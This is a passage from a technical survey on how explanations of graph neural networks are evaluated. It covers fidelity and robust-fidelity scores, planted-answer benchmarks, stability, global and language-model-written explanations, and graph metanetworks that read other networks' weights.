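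$\text{Fid}_-$ can also be negative. In the earlier example with five edges, keeping only the path A–B–D raised the probability from 0.95 to 0.98, which gives a score of −0.03. This counts as better than a perfect score of 0, although the probability rose because the explanation left out evidence against the class.

Both scores depend on the explanation's size. For example, an explanation that consists of the whole molecule has a perfect $\text{Fid}_-$ of zero. Researchers therefore also report sparsity, the share of the graph left out of the explanation, or $1 - |S|/|E|$ for a graph with $|E|$ edges. An explanation that includes two of a molecule's 20 bonds has a sparsity of 0.9. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) compares explanations only at equal sparsity, but many comparisons do not control for it.

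The two fidelity scores can contradict each other. For the earlier molecule with two interchangeable nitro groups, one group alone has a $\text{Fid}_-$ near zero, which is excellent, and a $\text{Fid}_+$ of zero, which is as bad as an irrelevant bond. In GraphFramEx, the framework by Amara and colleagues, users decide before scoring whether they want an explanation that is necessary, sufficient or both. For both, it takes the harmonic mean of $\text{Fid}_+$ and $1 - \text{Fid}_-$, which is 0.74 for the molecule with scores of 0.60 and 0.05. The single nitro group would get zero despite being sufficient, so the combined score is wrong for users who only want a sufficient explanation.

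### What counts as removing an edge

SubgraphX's published fidelity scores came from setting the features of the explanation's nodes to zero. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* argues that this left the edges in place, so the "removed" nodes could still relay messages. Its own tests block those messages.

Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, showed how much the method of removing edges matters. If a node averages three incoming messages, 3, 3 and 9, it gets 5. Deleting the two edges that carry the 3s and recomputing the average raises the node's value to 9, while setting those two messages to zero but still dividing by three lowers it to 3.

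An explainer has to remove or weaken edges to rank them, and a test removes edges to score that ranking. Both steps can change either the graph itself or only the messages. Di Mauro and colleagues built a version for each option of integrated gradients, a method that adds up an edge's gradients as its weight rises from 0 to 1. They scored both rankings under both kinds of removal, on nine datasets with three types of GNN.

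The graph isomorphism network (GIN) adds up messages without rescaling them, so the two kinds of removal are mathematically identical for it, and the scores matched to within 0.00001. The other two types of GNN rescale messages according to a node's neighbours. For these, how the rankings compared depended on the kind of removal in 10 of 11 combinations of dataset and GNN. In nine of them, each ranking scored higher under the kind of removal used to build it. An explainer can therefore come first on a benchmark partly because its designers and the evaluators happened to remove edges in the same way.

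### Graphs the GNN has never met

A more basic objection is that the graphs left after removal can be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike those the GNN was trained on. In MUTAG, the explanation of a mutagenic molecule may be a single NO₂ group with two bonds. As Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, computing $\text{Fid}_-$ means running the GNN on those two bonds alone, although it was trained on whole molecules. If the output changes, it may be because the input is unusual, not because anything important was removed.

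Edges with fractional weights cause a similar problem. In *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2025) took a BA-2motifs graph that a GNN had classified correctly. They weighted the edges of the planted shape at 0.9 and all others at 0.3, much as a good edge mask would, and the GNN misclassified the graph. They propose training a surrogate on graphs with fractional edge weights and explaining the surrogate instead. This again raises the question of whether a surrogate makes its predictions for the same reasons as the original model.

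Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, traced part of the problem to masks multiplying messages by numbers below 1. Each multiplication shrinks the message, and the shrinkage builds up from layer to layer, so by the last layer the GNN is working with numbers much smaller than any in its training. This happened even when they made the masks from the known correct explanations, so better explanations wouldn't fix it.

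GInX-Eval, a method that Di Mauro and colleagues describe, retrains the GNN on the altered graphs so that it isn't tested on kinds of graphs that were missing from its training data. But the retrained GNN is a different model and may learn to use information that the original ignored, so the result describes the data at least as much as the original GNN. Zheng and colleagues also object that many users can't retrain the model they want explained.

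### Smaller changes to the graph

Zheng and colleagues' own solution, robust fidelity, removes only a random part of what the ordinary scores remove:

$$\text{Fid}_{\alpha_1,+} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(G) - f\big(G \setminus R_{\alpha_1}(S)\big)\big]$$

$$\text{Fid}_{\alpha_2,-} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(G) - f\big(S \cup R_{\alpha_2}(G \setminus S)\big)\big]$$

Here $R_\alpha$ draws a random sample that includes each edge with probability $\alpha$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over many samples. Setting $\alpha_1$ to 1 and $\alpha_2$ to 0 gives the ordinary scores. For a molecule with 20 bonds, a two-bond explanation and $\alpha_2 = 0.9$, the GNN receives about 18 bonds instead of two.

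The robust score gives a weaker signal than ordinary fidelity. In the earlier nitro group example, the GNN's output is 0.9 with both bonds, 0.2 with one and 0.1 with neither. If the other 18 bonds have no effect, the correct explanation has a $\text{Fid}_-$ of 0 on both measures. An explanation made of two irrelevant bonds has an ordinary $\text{Fid}_-$ of 0.8, but its robust score with $\alpha_2 = 0.9$ is only about 0.13, because both nitro bonds survive in 81% of the samples. The robust score still ranks the two explanations correctly, but by a much smaller margin.

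On artificial and real data, robust fidelity agreed with known correct explanations more closely than the ordinary scores did. This is encouraging, though comparison with known correct explanations is also an imperfect test.

The noise-based alternative in NICE leaves every edge in place and spoils the content of its message. For a message $m$ and a mask value $\rho$, the GNN receives

$$\sqrt{\rho}\; m + \sqrt{1-\rho}\;\epsilon$$

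where $\epsilon$ points in a random direction and has the same length as $m$. Suppose the message has length 5 and $\rho$ is 0.25. An ordinary mask would shrink it to 1.25. With noise, its squared length is still 25 on average, so later layers receive numbers of a familiar size.

Luo and colleagues compared masking with noise on two sets of molecules, Rings-Count and Rings-Max. They protected either the edges of the known answer or an equal number of random edges, and measured on a normalised scale how much the GNN's original prediction deteriorated.

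| Deterioration of the prediction | Known answer protected | Random edges protected |
|---|---|---|
| Rings-Count, masking | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Rings-Count, noise | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Rings-Max, masking | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Rings-Max, noise | 0.14 | 0.13 |

Masking did great damage even when the protected edges were the right ones, which supports the objection about strange graphs. Noise did little damage in either column, which Luo and colleagues count as a success, but this is a weakness in a test of explanations. On Rings-Max, the GNN performed slightly better with random edges protected than with the known answer protected, so noise alone would not reveal which explanation was correct. Luo and colleagues' explainer compensates by searching for the smallest set of messages it has to restore, and it had the highest AUROC against known answers on all eight of their datasets.

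### Planted shapes that the GNN doesn't use

Comparing an explanation with a planted answer doesn't require altering any graphs, but it assumes that the GNN learned that answer. The best evidence that this assumption often fails comes from *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* by Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2022, revised until journal publication in 2025). They trained eight types of GNN on six artificial datasets and applied twelve explainers, mostly discarding GNNs with a training accuracy below 95%. Four datasets involved classifying whole graphs, and two involved classifying single nodes. The designs drew on work by Faber and colleagues, who had described common biases in such benchmarks.

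In the Grid dataset, half the graphs contain a three-by-three grid. No graph contains a square outside the grid, so a GNN can detect the grid by finding just one of its four squares. Suppose a GNN does this, and an explainer correctly gives that square's four nodes a score of 1 and every other node 0. This explanation is perfect, but its AUROC is only 0.72 when measured against all nine nodes of the grid.

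GNNs also learn to recognize one class and treat the other as a default, which Longa and colleagues call laziness. In the Grid-House dataset, graphs in one class contain both a grid and a house, while graphs in the other contain only one of the two. For graphs with both shapes, explanations that matched the ground-truth explanation also had high fidelity. For graphs with one shape, matching explanations had low fidelity, and the high-fidelity explanations included part of the random background. A GNN that has learned to detect the pair can classify all other graphs by the pair's absence, which a subgraph cannot show.

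In one test, Longa and colleagues used the Stars task, where the GNN must tell whether a graph contains one star shape, two, or more. They ran every trained GNN on graphs containing only stars, and all of them predicted "three or four", regardless of the actual number. Longa and colleagues conclude that the stars are not enough to characterise what the networks use. But in training the stars were attached to a random network, so a graph of bare stars is itself out-of-distribution. The experiment can't separate these two problems, and either would be enough to make a correct explanation fail one of the usual tests.

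A theorem by Zheng and colleagues offers some support for planted answers. Roughly, if a small subgraph determines the correct label and a GNN is nearly as accurate as possible, the subgraph also determines the GNN's prediction. This relationship is statistical and doesn't show how the GNN computes its prediction. For example, the presence of the whole grid can determine the prediction even if the GNN detects only a square or something that always accompanies the grid. The theorem also assumes that a graph can't contain two rival explanations, so it doesn't apply to the molecule with two nitro groups.

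Carefully designed graph generators, such as the one by Agarwal and colleagues, help with some of this, but it's impossible to tell from the data alone whether a GNN learned a shortcut. Longa and colleagues suggest comparing the two kinds of test, since an explanation with high fidelity that misses the planted shape is a sign that the GNN learned something else. This comparison is useful as long as the fidelity score isn't distorted by unusual graphs.

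### Scores that guessing can reach

An explainer's score means little unless it is compared with the score of random guesses. The 2020 survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* made this comparison by giving edges random scores and measuring their fidelity. Most explainers did better than random, but DeepLift, a heat-map method, did worse on BA-Shapes and a second artificial dataset.

Random explanations can also score well when the correct explanation is known. Luo and colleagues, who developed NICE, kept the top 30% of edges and computed the F1 score, which combines the share of kept edges that are correct with the share of correct edges that are kept. On Rings-Count, random edges scored 0.41, GNNExplainer 0.52 and NICE 0.59, so random edges achieved more than two-thirds of NICE's score. On Benzene, another set of molecules, random edges beat GNNExplainer by 0.31 to 0.26. But GNNExplainer's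 AUROC on the same data was 0.62, compared with 0.52 for random edges, so whether it does better than guessing depends on the measure.

Simple methods can also match elaborate ones. On mutagenicity data, plain gradients had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.86 for PGExplainer and 0.67 for GNNExplainer. But on molecules labelled by whether they contain an alkane and a carbonyl group, gradients scored 0.34, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. How well gradients appear to work therefore depends on which of these datasets a benchmark includes.

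Comparing an explainer's deletions with random ones, as Nerini and colleagues do with a measure called pertinence, also gives some protection against the effects of unfamiliar graphs. Both kinds of deletion produce such graphs, so if the model's score falls faster under the explainer's order, the drop is harder to attribute to missing edges alone. The protection isn't complete, because removing the edges of one ring may produce a less familiar molecule than removing edges scattered across it.

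### Stability under repetition and retraining

Stability is how little an explanation changes when it should stay the same. Researchers use the term for consistency across repeated runs on one GNN, across small changes in the input, and across GNNs retrained from different random starts. Results for one of these don't carry over to the others.

Nerini and colleagues measured repeated runs. They scale two explanations $s_1$ and $s_2$ to length 1 and compute

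$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{s}_1 - \hat{s}_2 \rVert$$

Gradient methods scored exactly 1 because they involve no random choices. GNNExplainer scored 0.96 to 0.99 on edges, and GraphMask, which learns which messages it can erase, scored 0.80 to 0.89. These scores overstate how stable the explainers are, since two long lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 would score about 0.65. Two masks can also be nearly proportional while their top few edges differ, which may be why GNNExplainer appears stable here although its six top-ranked edges varied greatly between runs on Tree-Grid.

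Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026), in *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, retrained the GNNs themselves. Three types of GNN learned to distinguish two kinds of 300-node random graph. In Erdős–Rényi graphs, edges connect nodes at random. In Barabási–Albert graphs, new nodes are more likely to attach to well-connected ones, which produces a few hubs. Each node had four features: its degree (number of edges), the average degree of its neighbours, how often its neighbours are connected to each other, and its core number, which measures how deeply it sits in a densely connected part of the graph.

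Every GNN reached 100% accuracy, but GNNExplainer's feature scores changed with the type of GNN, the number of layers, the size of the internal representations and the random seed. According to theory, degree is the main difference between the two kinds of graph, yet it often scored no higher than neighbours' degree or core number. Only the low score for connections among neighbours was consistent, and it matched the theory. Results were similar for randomised versions of four real networks, including the internet and US airports.

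Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov conclude that GNNExplainer's scores can't support general claims about what distinguishes the graphs. This conclusion is justified, but the study is weaker evidence that the explanations are wrong. In a Barabási–Albert graph where each new node arrives with three edges, practically every node has a core number of 3, while core numbers in a random graph of the same size vary. Hubs also raise the average degree of neighbours. Both features separate the two kinds of graph very well, so it may make sense for a GNN to use them. GNNs trained from different seeds may rely on different features, in which case faithful explanations would differ too. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov acknowledge that either the GNN or GNNExplainer could be the source of the variation. Running GNNExplainer repeatedly on each trained GNN would help to separate the two.

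### Which explainers do well

Longa and colleagues ranked explainers by AUROC against the planted answer and by fidelity averaged over many thresholds for turning a mask into a subgraph. For whole graphs, they used a harmonic mean, as GraphFramEx does, to combine the fidelity scores for removing the subgraph and for isolating it. SubgraphX had the best average rank across types of GNN on both measures. The pairing of explainer and GNN with the highest AUROC used plain gradients on edges, and the pairing with the highest fidelity used integrated gradients on edges.

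For single nodes, GNNExplainer had the best average rank on both measures. Grad-CAM gave the best single match to the planted answers. Explainers that score edges did better on whole graphs, while those that score nodes did better on single nodes. Among the types of GNN, GIN was the hardest to explain on whole graphs, but its explanations had the highest fidelity on single nodes.

Nerini and colleagues tested eight explainers on five datasets, each with node and edge tasks, without using planted answers. They generated about two million explanations. Besides measuring pertinence, they counted how many edges or features they had to change, in the order the explainer ranked them, before the prediction changed, up to a limit of 100. For node classification, the average count was 37 edges with integrated gradients, 38 with input × gradient, 43 with GNNExplainer and 61 with GraphMask. For features,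 it was 25 with input × gradient and 83 with GraphMask.

GNNExplainer, the most widely tested method, shows how far the verdicts diverge:

| Test | Best explainer | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|
| Planted answer, whole graphs (Longa and colleagues) | SubgraphX on average | Not first on any dataset |
| Fidelity, whole graphs (Longa and colleagues) | SubgraphX on average | First on one of four datasets |
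| Planted answer and fidelity, single nodes (Longa and colleagues) | GNNExplainer on average | First |
| Pertinence of edges (Nerini and colleagues) | Integrated gradients | 0.48 to 0.60, close to guessing |
| Pertinence of features (Nerini and colleagues) | Input × gradient and integrated gradients | 0.60 to 0.90 |
| Known groups in molecules, AUROC (Luo and colleagues) | NICE | Ninth of ten, ahead of random edges |

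The results conflict most on node predictions, and much of the conflict comes from differences in scoring. Longa and colleagues turned edge masks into node scores by averaging the scores of the edges at each node, which can hide errors in how the edges were ranked, whereas Nerini and colleagues deleted edges in ranked order. For node predictions, Longa and colleagues also measured fidelity only by keeping the explanation and removing the rest of the graph, because removing the explanation might remove the node being classified. They note that this test favours large explanations. They also kept each method's result only for the class it explained best, so a method could fail on the other classes without dropping in rank.

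The studies agree more about gradient methods. As a group, these were also the best on single nodes in Longa and colleagues' study, and they did well in Nerini and colleagues' tests with a small fraction of the computation GNNExplainer needs. The evidence is less clear for whole graphs, which Nerini and colleagues didn't test. They also excluded SubgraphX, PGExplainer and GNN-LRP, some for lack of an open-source licence and others because they don't score both edges and features, so their tests didn't compare those methods with input × gradient.

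For a GNN that makes predictions about nodes or edges, input × gradient is the sensible first choice. Nerini and colleagues warn that pertinence can vary between datasets. They recommend that users check it on 50 to 100 of their own cases at first, and on at least 200 before relying on the explanations in production.

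## Whole-model patterns and written explanations, 2022 to 2026

An accurate explanation of one prediction does not show what the GNN will do with the next graph. Even hundreds of explanations may not show this, because each highlighted subgraph is only an example of some rule.

Suppose a GNN has to find groups of four nodes that all link to one another, and an explainer highlights such a group in every graph. The GNN may have learned that exact shape or a looser rule that the shape also satisfies, for instance that each node has three neighbours of a different colour. If every graph in the data that fits the looser rule also contains the shape, the highlighted subgraphs will look the same either way. Single-prediction explanations also fail for a class that the GNN treats as a default, as in the Grid-House dataset.

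### Generating a typical graph

The looser rule about colours comes from a real GNN. Wang and Shen (2022), in *GNNInterpreter*, found it with a method that searches for the graph $G$ with the highest value of

$$\phi_c(G) + \mu \cos\big(\psi(G), \bar\psi_c\big)$$

Here $\phi_c(G)$ is the GNN's score for class $c$ before conversion to a probability, $\psi(G)$ is its internal representation of the whole graph, and $\bar\psi_c$ is the average of that representation over the training graphs in class $c$. The cosine is 1 when $\psi(G)$ and $\bar\psi_c$ point in the same direction, and $\mu$ is the weight given to the cosine.

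GNNInterpreter uses only gradients, whereas XGNN trains a second network to add edges. It starts with a fixed number of nodes and assigns a probability to every possible edge and every node type. In each step it draws ten sample graphs, using the same smoothed coin toss as PGExplainer, runs the GNN on them and adjusts the probabilities to raise the objective. Penalties keep the graph small and connected. On MUTAG the search took 12 seconds per class, compared with 128 for XGNN.

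The cosine term is meant to keep the search close to real data. When Wang and Shen left it out for the mutagenic class, the GNN's score was much higher, but the generated graphs contained no NO₂ groups. With the term, the graph they show for this class had five NO₂ groups. Their graph for the non-mutagenic class had no oxygen atoms and no obvious pattern.

A generated graph only suggests what the GNN might have learned, so Wang and Shen tested their guesses on new graphs. For the four-node shape, they drew seven decoys that fit the colour rule without being the shape, and attached each one to the same 5,000 background graphs. With six of the decoys, the GNN detected the shape in about 60% of the graphs, despite 99.6% accuracy on ordinary test data. With the seventh, it did so in only 2 of 5,000, so the colour rule is close to what the GNN learned but incomplete. For another shape, eight decoys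 led to false detections in 55% to 88% of cases.

For MUTAG, they attached between zero and five NO₂ groups to 1,000 small random graphs:

| NO₂ groups | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of "mutagenic" | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.93 |

This GNN classifies a graph as harmless unless it contains enough NO₂, which explains why the generated graph for the harmless class had no pattern. But the exact numbers probably don't apply to real molecules. The average molecule in the dataset has about 18 atoms, and five NO₂ groups would take up 15 of them. The GNN also classified 95% of the test molecules correctly, which it could hardly have done if it required four groups.

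### Graphs that could not exist

GNNInterpreter's objective does not enforce the rules of chemistry. *GIN-Graph* (Yue, Qu and Gan, 2025) shows two useless graphs for the non-mutagenic class. In one, nearly every atom bonds to every other atom, and the other is a single long chain. The target GNN gave both graphs a probability of nearly 100% for that class, and both had a cosine similarity above 0.9, so a search that maximises these two quantities could return either.

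Their own method, GIN-Graph, trains a generative adversarial network, which is a pair of networks with opposing goals. The generator turns random numbers into a graph. The discriminator, itself a GNN, learns to tell generated graphs from real members of the class. The generator minimises

$$L_G + \lambda L_c$$

where $L_G$ is low when the discriminator rates the generated graph as real, and $L_c$ is low when the target GNN assigns it to the chosen class.

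Yue and colleagues then filter the results with a validation score:

$$v = \sqrt[3]{s \cdot p \cdot d}, \qquad d = e^{-(x-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

Here $s$ is the cosine similarity, $p$ is the class probability and $x$ is the number of edges per node, while $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are now the mean and standard deviation of $x$ across real graphs in the class. For non-mutagenic molecules, $\mu$ is 1.12 and $\sigma$ is 0.044. A chain of 20 atoms has 19 bonds, so $x$ is 0.95 and $d$ is about 0.0006. Even with $p = 1$ and $s = 0.9$, the chain's validation score is only 0.08.

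For a GNN that had to recognise a planted house, GIN-Graph's ten best graphs averaged 0.97 on this score and GNNInterpreter's averaged 0.12. The comparison favours GIN-Graph, because the score is higher for graphs that resemble real ones, and the discriminator trains the generator to produce such graphs. Yue and colleagues also chose which graphs to display by eye, using their knowledge of each dataset, which favours plausible graphs. On two classes of another dataset, GIN-Graph's best graphs averaged below 0.01, but Yue and colleagues still judged the displayed ones acceptable.

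The score doesn't guarantee a chemically possible molecule either. It measures the overall ratio of bonds to atoms, so a molecule containing a carbon atom with six bonds can pass if its other atoms have few. *MAGE* (2024) assembles molecules from whole substructures instead of single atoms, and in its tests the finished molecules were always valid. It extracts the substructures and scores each one by the class probability the target GNN gives it in isolation. But the method works only for molecules, and GNNs are least reliable on unfamiliar inputs such as lone fragments.

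Some of the impossible graphs may also be worth keeping. If a GNN predicts "non-mutagenic" by default, almost any graph without NO₂ gets a high score for that class, including a tangle of atoms. The tangle accurately reflects how the GNN classifies graphs, even though it is useless as a picture of a harmless molecule. Similarly, a method that generated only realistic graphs would probably have returned the correct four-node shape and hidden the colour rule. Chemists looking for ideas about molecules need valid graphs, but developers looking for faults in a GNN can also learn from the impossible ones.

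### What individual neurons respond to

Readers of a generated graph must work out which of its parts matter. *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis* (Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues, 2023) instead describes each of a GNN's neurons separately. After the last round of message passing, each node in the paper's GNNs has a list of 64 numbers. A neuron is one position in that list, and it fires on the nodes where the number in that position exceeds a threshold.

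The method looks for a logical description that picks out the same nodes. For molecules, the building blocks are simple statements such as "is oxygen", "is next to two oxygens" and "has three neighbours". The search scores all of these and their negations, keeps the ten best, joins them to other statements with "and" or "or", and repeats. The score of a description $C$ for a neuron that fires on the set of nodes $T$ is

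$$\frac{|C \cap T|}{|C \cup T|} \times \frac{\text{activation inside } C}{\text{total activation}}$$

averaged over the training graphs, with the threshold that gives the best result.

Suppose a neuron has the value 4 on the nitrogen of an NO₂ group, 3 on each oxygen, 2 on the carbon next to the group and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 1. The description "is oxygen, or is next to two oxygens" covers the three atoms of the group. The neuron fires on those three atoms and the carbon, so the overlap is 3/4. The three atoms account for 10 of the 12 units of activation, so the score is 0.75 × 0.83, or about 0.63.

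In a GNN trained on MUTAG, one neuron matched NO₂ groups with a score of 0.93, another responded to carbon rings, and a third responded to everything else. At least three neurons detected NO₂ in slightly different ways, so switching one of them off is a poor test of its importance. Another GNN classified films as action or romance from the network of actors. Nearly all its active neurons depended on how many links a node had. One that fired at seven or fewer links counted towards action, and one that fired at five or fewer counted towards romance. This GNN seems to separate the genres by small differences in the size of actor groups.

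The class score in these GNNs is a weighted sum of each neuron's total over all nodes, so the weights show which class a neuron supports without the need for a surrogate. The weak point is the match between neuron and description, which scored only around 0.5 for the most important neurons for MUTAG and for Reddit threads. The descriptions therefore miss a good part of what those neurons do. The building blocks listed in the appendix to *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis* also don't include rings, so "carbon ring" is a human interpretation of the pictures, although the ring neurons typically contributed much more to the prediction than the others.

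Longer training made the neurons harder to describe. Two models trained on MUTAG, one for 100 passes through the data and one for 400, had the same test accuracy, but the neurons were clearly more interpretable in the model trained for 100 passes. Stopping training early may therefore make a GNN easier to interpret with little loss of accuracy.

### Rules written by a language model

Both approaches work best on small graphs with few node types. In a citation network, a paper's two-step neighbourhood can contain thousands of papers, each with hundreds of features, and the same subgraph almost never occurs twice. *GNNXEMPLAR* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses written rules to describe classes of nodes in such networks.

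Their method, GnnXemplar, first picks representative nodes, or exemplars. For each training node, it finds the five nodes with the most similar internal representations among those the GNN puts in the same class. A node covers every training node that has it among its five. GnnXemplar repeatedly picks the node that covers the most uncovered nodes, until the exemplars cover 95% of the training set. This greedy procedure always covers at least 63% as many nodes as the best possible set of the same number of exemplars.

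A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, then writes a rule for each exemplar. It receives summaries of up to 50 nodes that the exemplar represents and up to 50 that it doesn't. Each summary contains the node's features, the share of its neighbours that the GNN assigns to each class, and how far the neighbours' features differ on average from the exemplar's. The language model writes a short Python function that should return "true" for the first group and "false" for the second. GnnXemplar runs the function and sends the mistakes back for revision, stopping at 95% accuracy or after five rounds. The language model then translates the code into a sentence. A class's full rule is its exemplars' rules joined by "or". For example, a paper belongs to "Rule Learning" if it mentions terms such as "inductive logic programming", or if most papers within two citation steps belong to that class.

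Because the rules are code, anyone can run them on new nodes and count how often they agree with the GNN. Armgaan and colleagues call this share fidelity, although measuring it doesn't involve removing edges. It ranged from 0.78 to 0.93 on eight datasets. GNNInterpreter, the neuron method and a third rival reached at most 0.56 on the datasets where they ran, but they were designed for classifying whole graphs. Fidelity also doesn't reflect every gap between the rules and the GNN. On WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles, the rules were right 98% of the time when they assigned a node to a class, but they found only 58% of the nodes that the GNN put in that class.

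The rules have a more serious weakness as explanations, because they can use the GNN's own predictions for the neighbours. A rule such as "This paper is about neural networks because the GNN classifies most of the papers around it that way" may agree with the GNN very often, since neighbouring nodes share much of their input, but it doesn't explain how the GNN recognised any of those papers. Running the method without the neighbours' predicted classes would show how much of the agreement depends on them. The test also measures how well the code agrees with the GNN, not how well the sentence does. In the Rule Learning example, the code gives points for keywords and for the neighbours' classes and has exact cut-offs, which the sentence leaves out.

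A rule that GnnXemplar produced for a network of users from a question-and-answer site shows why checking against the GNN is still worthwhile. The rule described inactive users as having mostly inactive neighbours, which looked like a mistake because they mostly link to active users. When Armgaan and colleagues plotted the GNN's predictions, they found that it had wrongly classified many of those active neighbours as inactive. The rule correctly described the GNN's predictions, but a reader judging it by common sense would have rejected it.

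### Turning a subgraph into a story

*GraphXAIN*, by Mateusz Cedro and David Martens, explains individual predictions in words. In their experiments, GNNExplainer first produces a subgraph and a list of feature scores. GPT-4o then receives these along with a description of the dataset, the node's feature values, its neighbours' labels and the GNN's prediction. It writes a short narrative that mentions only the most important features, with at most seven features and seven nodes displayed.

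GNNExplainer's feature scores show how much a feature matters, but not which class it favours or why. GPT-4o is prompted to suggest why each feature "contributed in a certain direction", with the instruction "Try to introduce external knowledge that you might have."

In one example, a GNN predicted whether basketball players earn more than the median salary. In the narrative for a player predicted to have a high salary, playing small forward helps because small forwards are versatile and often well paid. In the narrative for a player predicted to have a low salary, the same position counts against him because it is less often associated with high pay. Another narrative about the second player, based on a larger subgraph, describes small forward as a common position among well-paid players. At least some of these reasons must come from GPT-4o rather than from the GNN.

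### What readers approved of

Armgaan and colleagues surveyed 60 people with a background in computer science or engineering and at least basic knowledge of machine learning. In each of five questions, participants saw a rule for a whole class both as text and as a subgraph, and said which they preferred. They were asked to consider how clearly each version conveyed the model's reasoning, whether it would apply to the whole class, whether the format suited them, and which one they would rely on to understand or trust the model.

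Participants chose the text over the subgraph in 200 of 300 comparisons, and 45 of the 60 participants chose the text more often. Subgraphs can't display hundreds of features, so the researchers removed feature information from the text as well. People did not choose text automatically. When one question used a deliberately small and simple subgraph, only 36 chose the text and 24 chose the subgraph, a difference that could be due to chance.

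Cedro and Martens surveyed 20 machine learning researchers and practitioners. Each saw six explanations, covering salaries and film ratings in three formats: GNNExplainer's output, the narrative, and both together. Participants rated their agreement with eight statements on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Statement concerned | GNNExplainer | Narrative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being understandable | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
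| Increasing trust in the prediction | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Giving insight into the factors | 3.9 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Clarity and thoroughness | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Confidence in the prediction | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Being convincing | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Suitability for telling others | 2.8 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Likelihood of future use | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

The combination scored significantly higher than GNNExplainer's output alone on all eight statements. The narrative alone scored significantly higher on four, which covered how understandable, clear and convincing the explanation was and how suitable it was for telling others. Of the 20 participants, 19 (95%) said narratives were a useful addition to explaining the GNN's predictions.

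These studies are good evidence that most readers find sentences easier to follow than subgraphs. This matters because an explanation that nobody can follow is of little use, however faithful it is. But the participants couldn't check whether an explanation matched the GNN, so their approval is evidence only of plausibility. The Armgaan survey compared two formats for the same content, and participants could have voted the same way if that content had been wrong.

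Some of the high ratings in the GraphXAIN survey may even be a cause for concern. The salary model had an AUROC of 0.80, so it makes a fair number of mistakes. A narrative does harm if it raises readers' confidence in the model's wrong predictions as much as in its right ones, and the survey didn't separate ratings for wrong predictions from ratings for right ones. One test would be to give GPT-4o randomly shuffled feature scores and show readers the resulting narratives. If the ratings stayed the same, they would reflect GPT-4o's prose and not the GNN. A stricter test would ask readers to use an explanation to predict the GNN's output on a new node, which they can do reliably only if the explanation describes the GNN.

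## Reading the weights of other networks, 2023 to 2026

Nearly every explainer described so far runs the target model on some input and measures the result. Researchers can also examine a model's weights without running it. A metanetwork is a neural network that takes another network's weights as input. Since 2023, several groups have built metanetworks as GNNs, because a neural network is a graph. These GNNs usually predict a single property of the target, such as its accuracy or whether someone has altered it, and it's debatable whether that explains anything.

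### From a list of weights to a graph

Take a very small network with one input $x$, two hidden neurons and one output:

$$y = 3\,\sigma(2x) + 5\,\sigma(x)$$

Here $\sigma$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The first hidden neuron multiplies the input by 2, and the second multiplies it by 1. The output is three times the first neuron's result plus five times the second's, so for $x = 1$ it is 11. A file might store this network as the list 2, 1, 3, 5. If we swap the two hidden neurons along with their weights, the list becomes 1, 2, 5, 3. The output is still 11, because the sum has the same two terms in a different order.

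A metanetwork that takes a list of weights as input has to learn from examples that two lists describe the same function if they differ only in the order of the neurons in a hidden layer. This quickly becomes impractical as layers grow, since a layer of ten neurons has more than 3.6 million possible orders and a layer of 64 has about $10^{89}$.

The graph version has one node per neuron and one edge per weight, with the weight as the edge's feature. One hidden node has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3, and the other has an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 5. The hidden nodes have no order, and a GNN sums its messages, so it gives the same answer for both versions of the network.

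A metanetwork that treated the weights as an unordered set couldn't distinguish 2, 1, 3, 5 from 1, 2, 3, 5, although the second network gives a different output, 13, for $x = 1$. The input and output neurons also have a fixed order, because each stands for a particular pixel or class. Graph metanetworks therefore label those nodes with their positions and give all the hidden nodes in a layer the same label.

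### The first graph metanetworks

*Graph Metanetworks for Processing Diverse Neural Architectures* (Lim, Maron and colleagues, 2023) extended this idea from simple layers to most layers in use at the time. Image classifiers, for example, apply the same few weights all over an image. If a filter of four weights is applied at four positions in a small image, a graph with one edge per use of a weight has 16 edges. The paper's graph has four, one per weight, however large the image is.

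Their main test was to predict an image classifier's accuracy from its weights alone. They trained about 30,000 classifiers of five kinds, with between 970 and 87,658 weights each. The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 if the metanetwork ranks the classifiers correctly by accuracy and about 0 if its ranking is random.

| Input to the metanetwork | 15,000 training networks | 1,500 training networks | Trained on narrow networks, tested on wider ones |
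|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | 0.908 | 0.828 | 0.780 |
| List of weights | 0.883 | 0.758 | 0.566 |
| Unordered set of weights | 0.559 | 0.290 | 0.380 |

With plenty of training examples, the list-based metanetwork did almost as well as the graph-based one. The graph-based metanetwork's advantage was larger when examples were scarce or when the test networks were wider than any in training, as one would expect if the list-based metanetwork had to use some of its examples to learn the symmetry.

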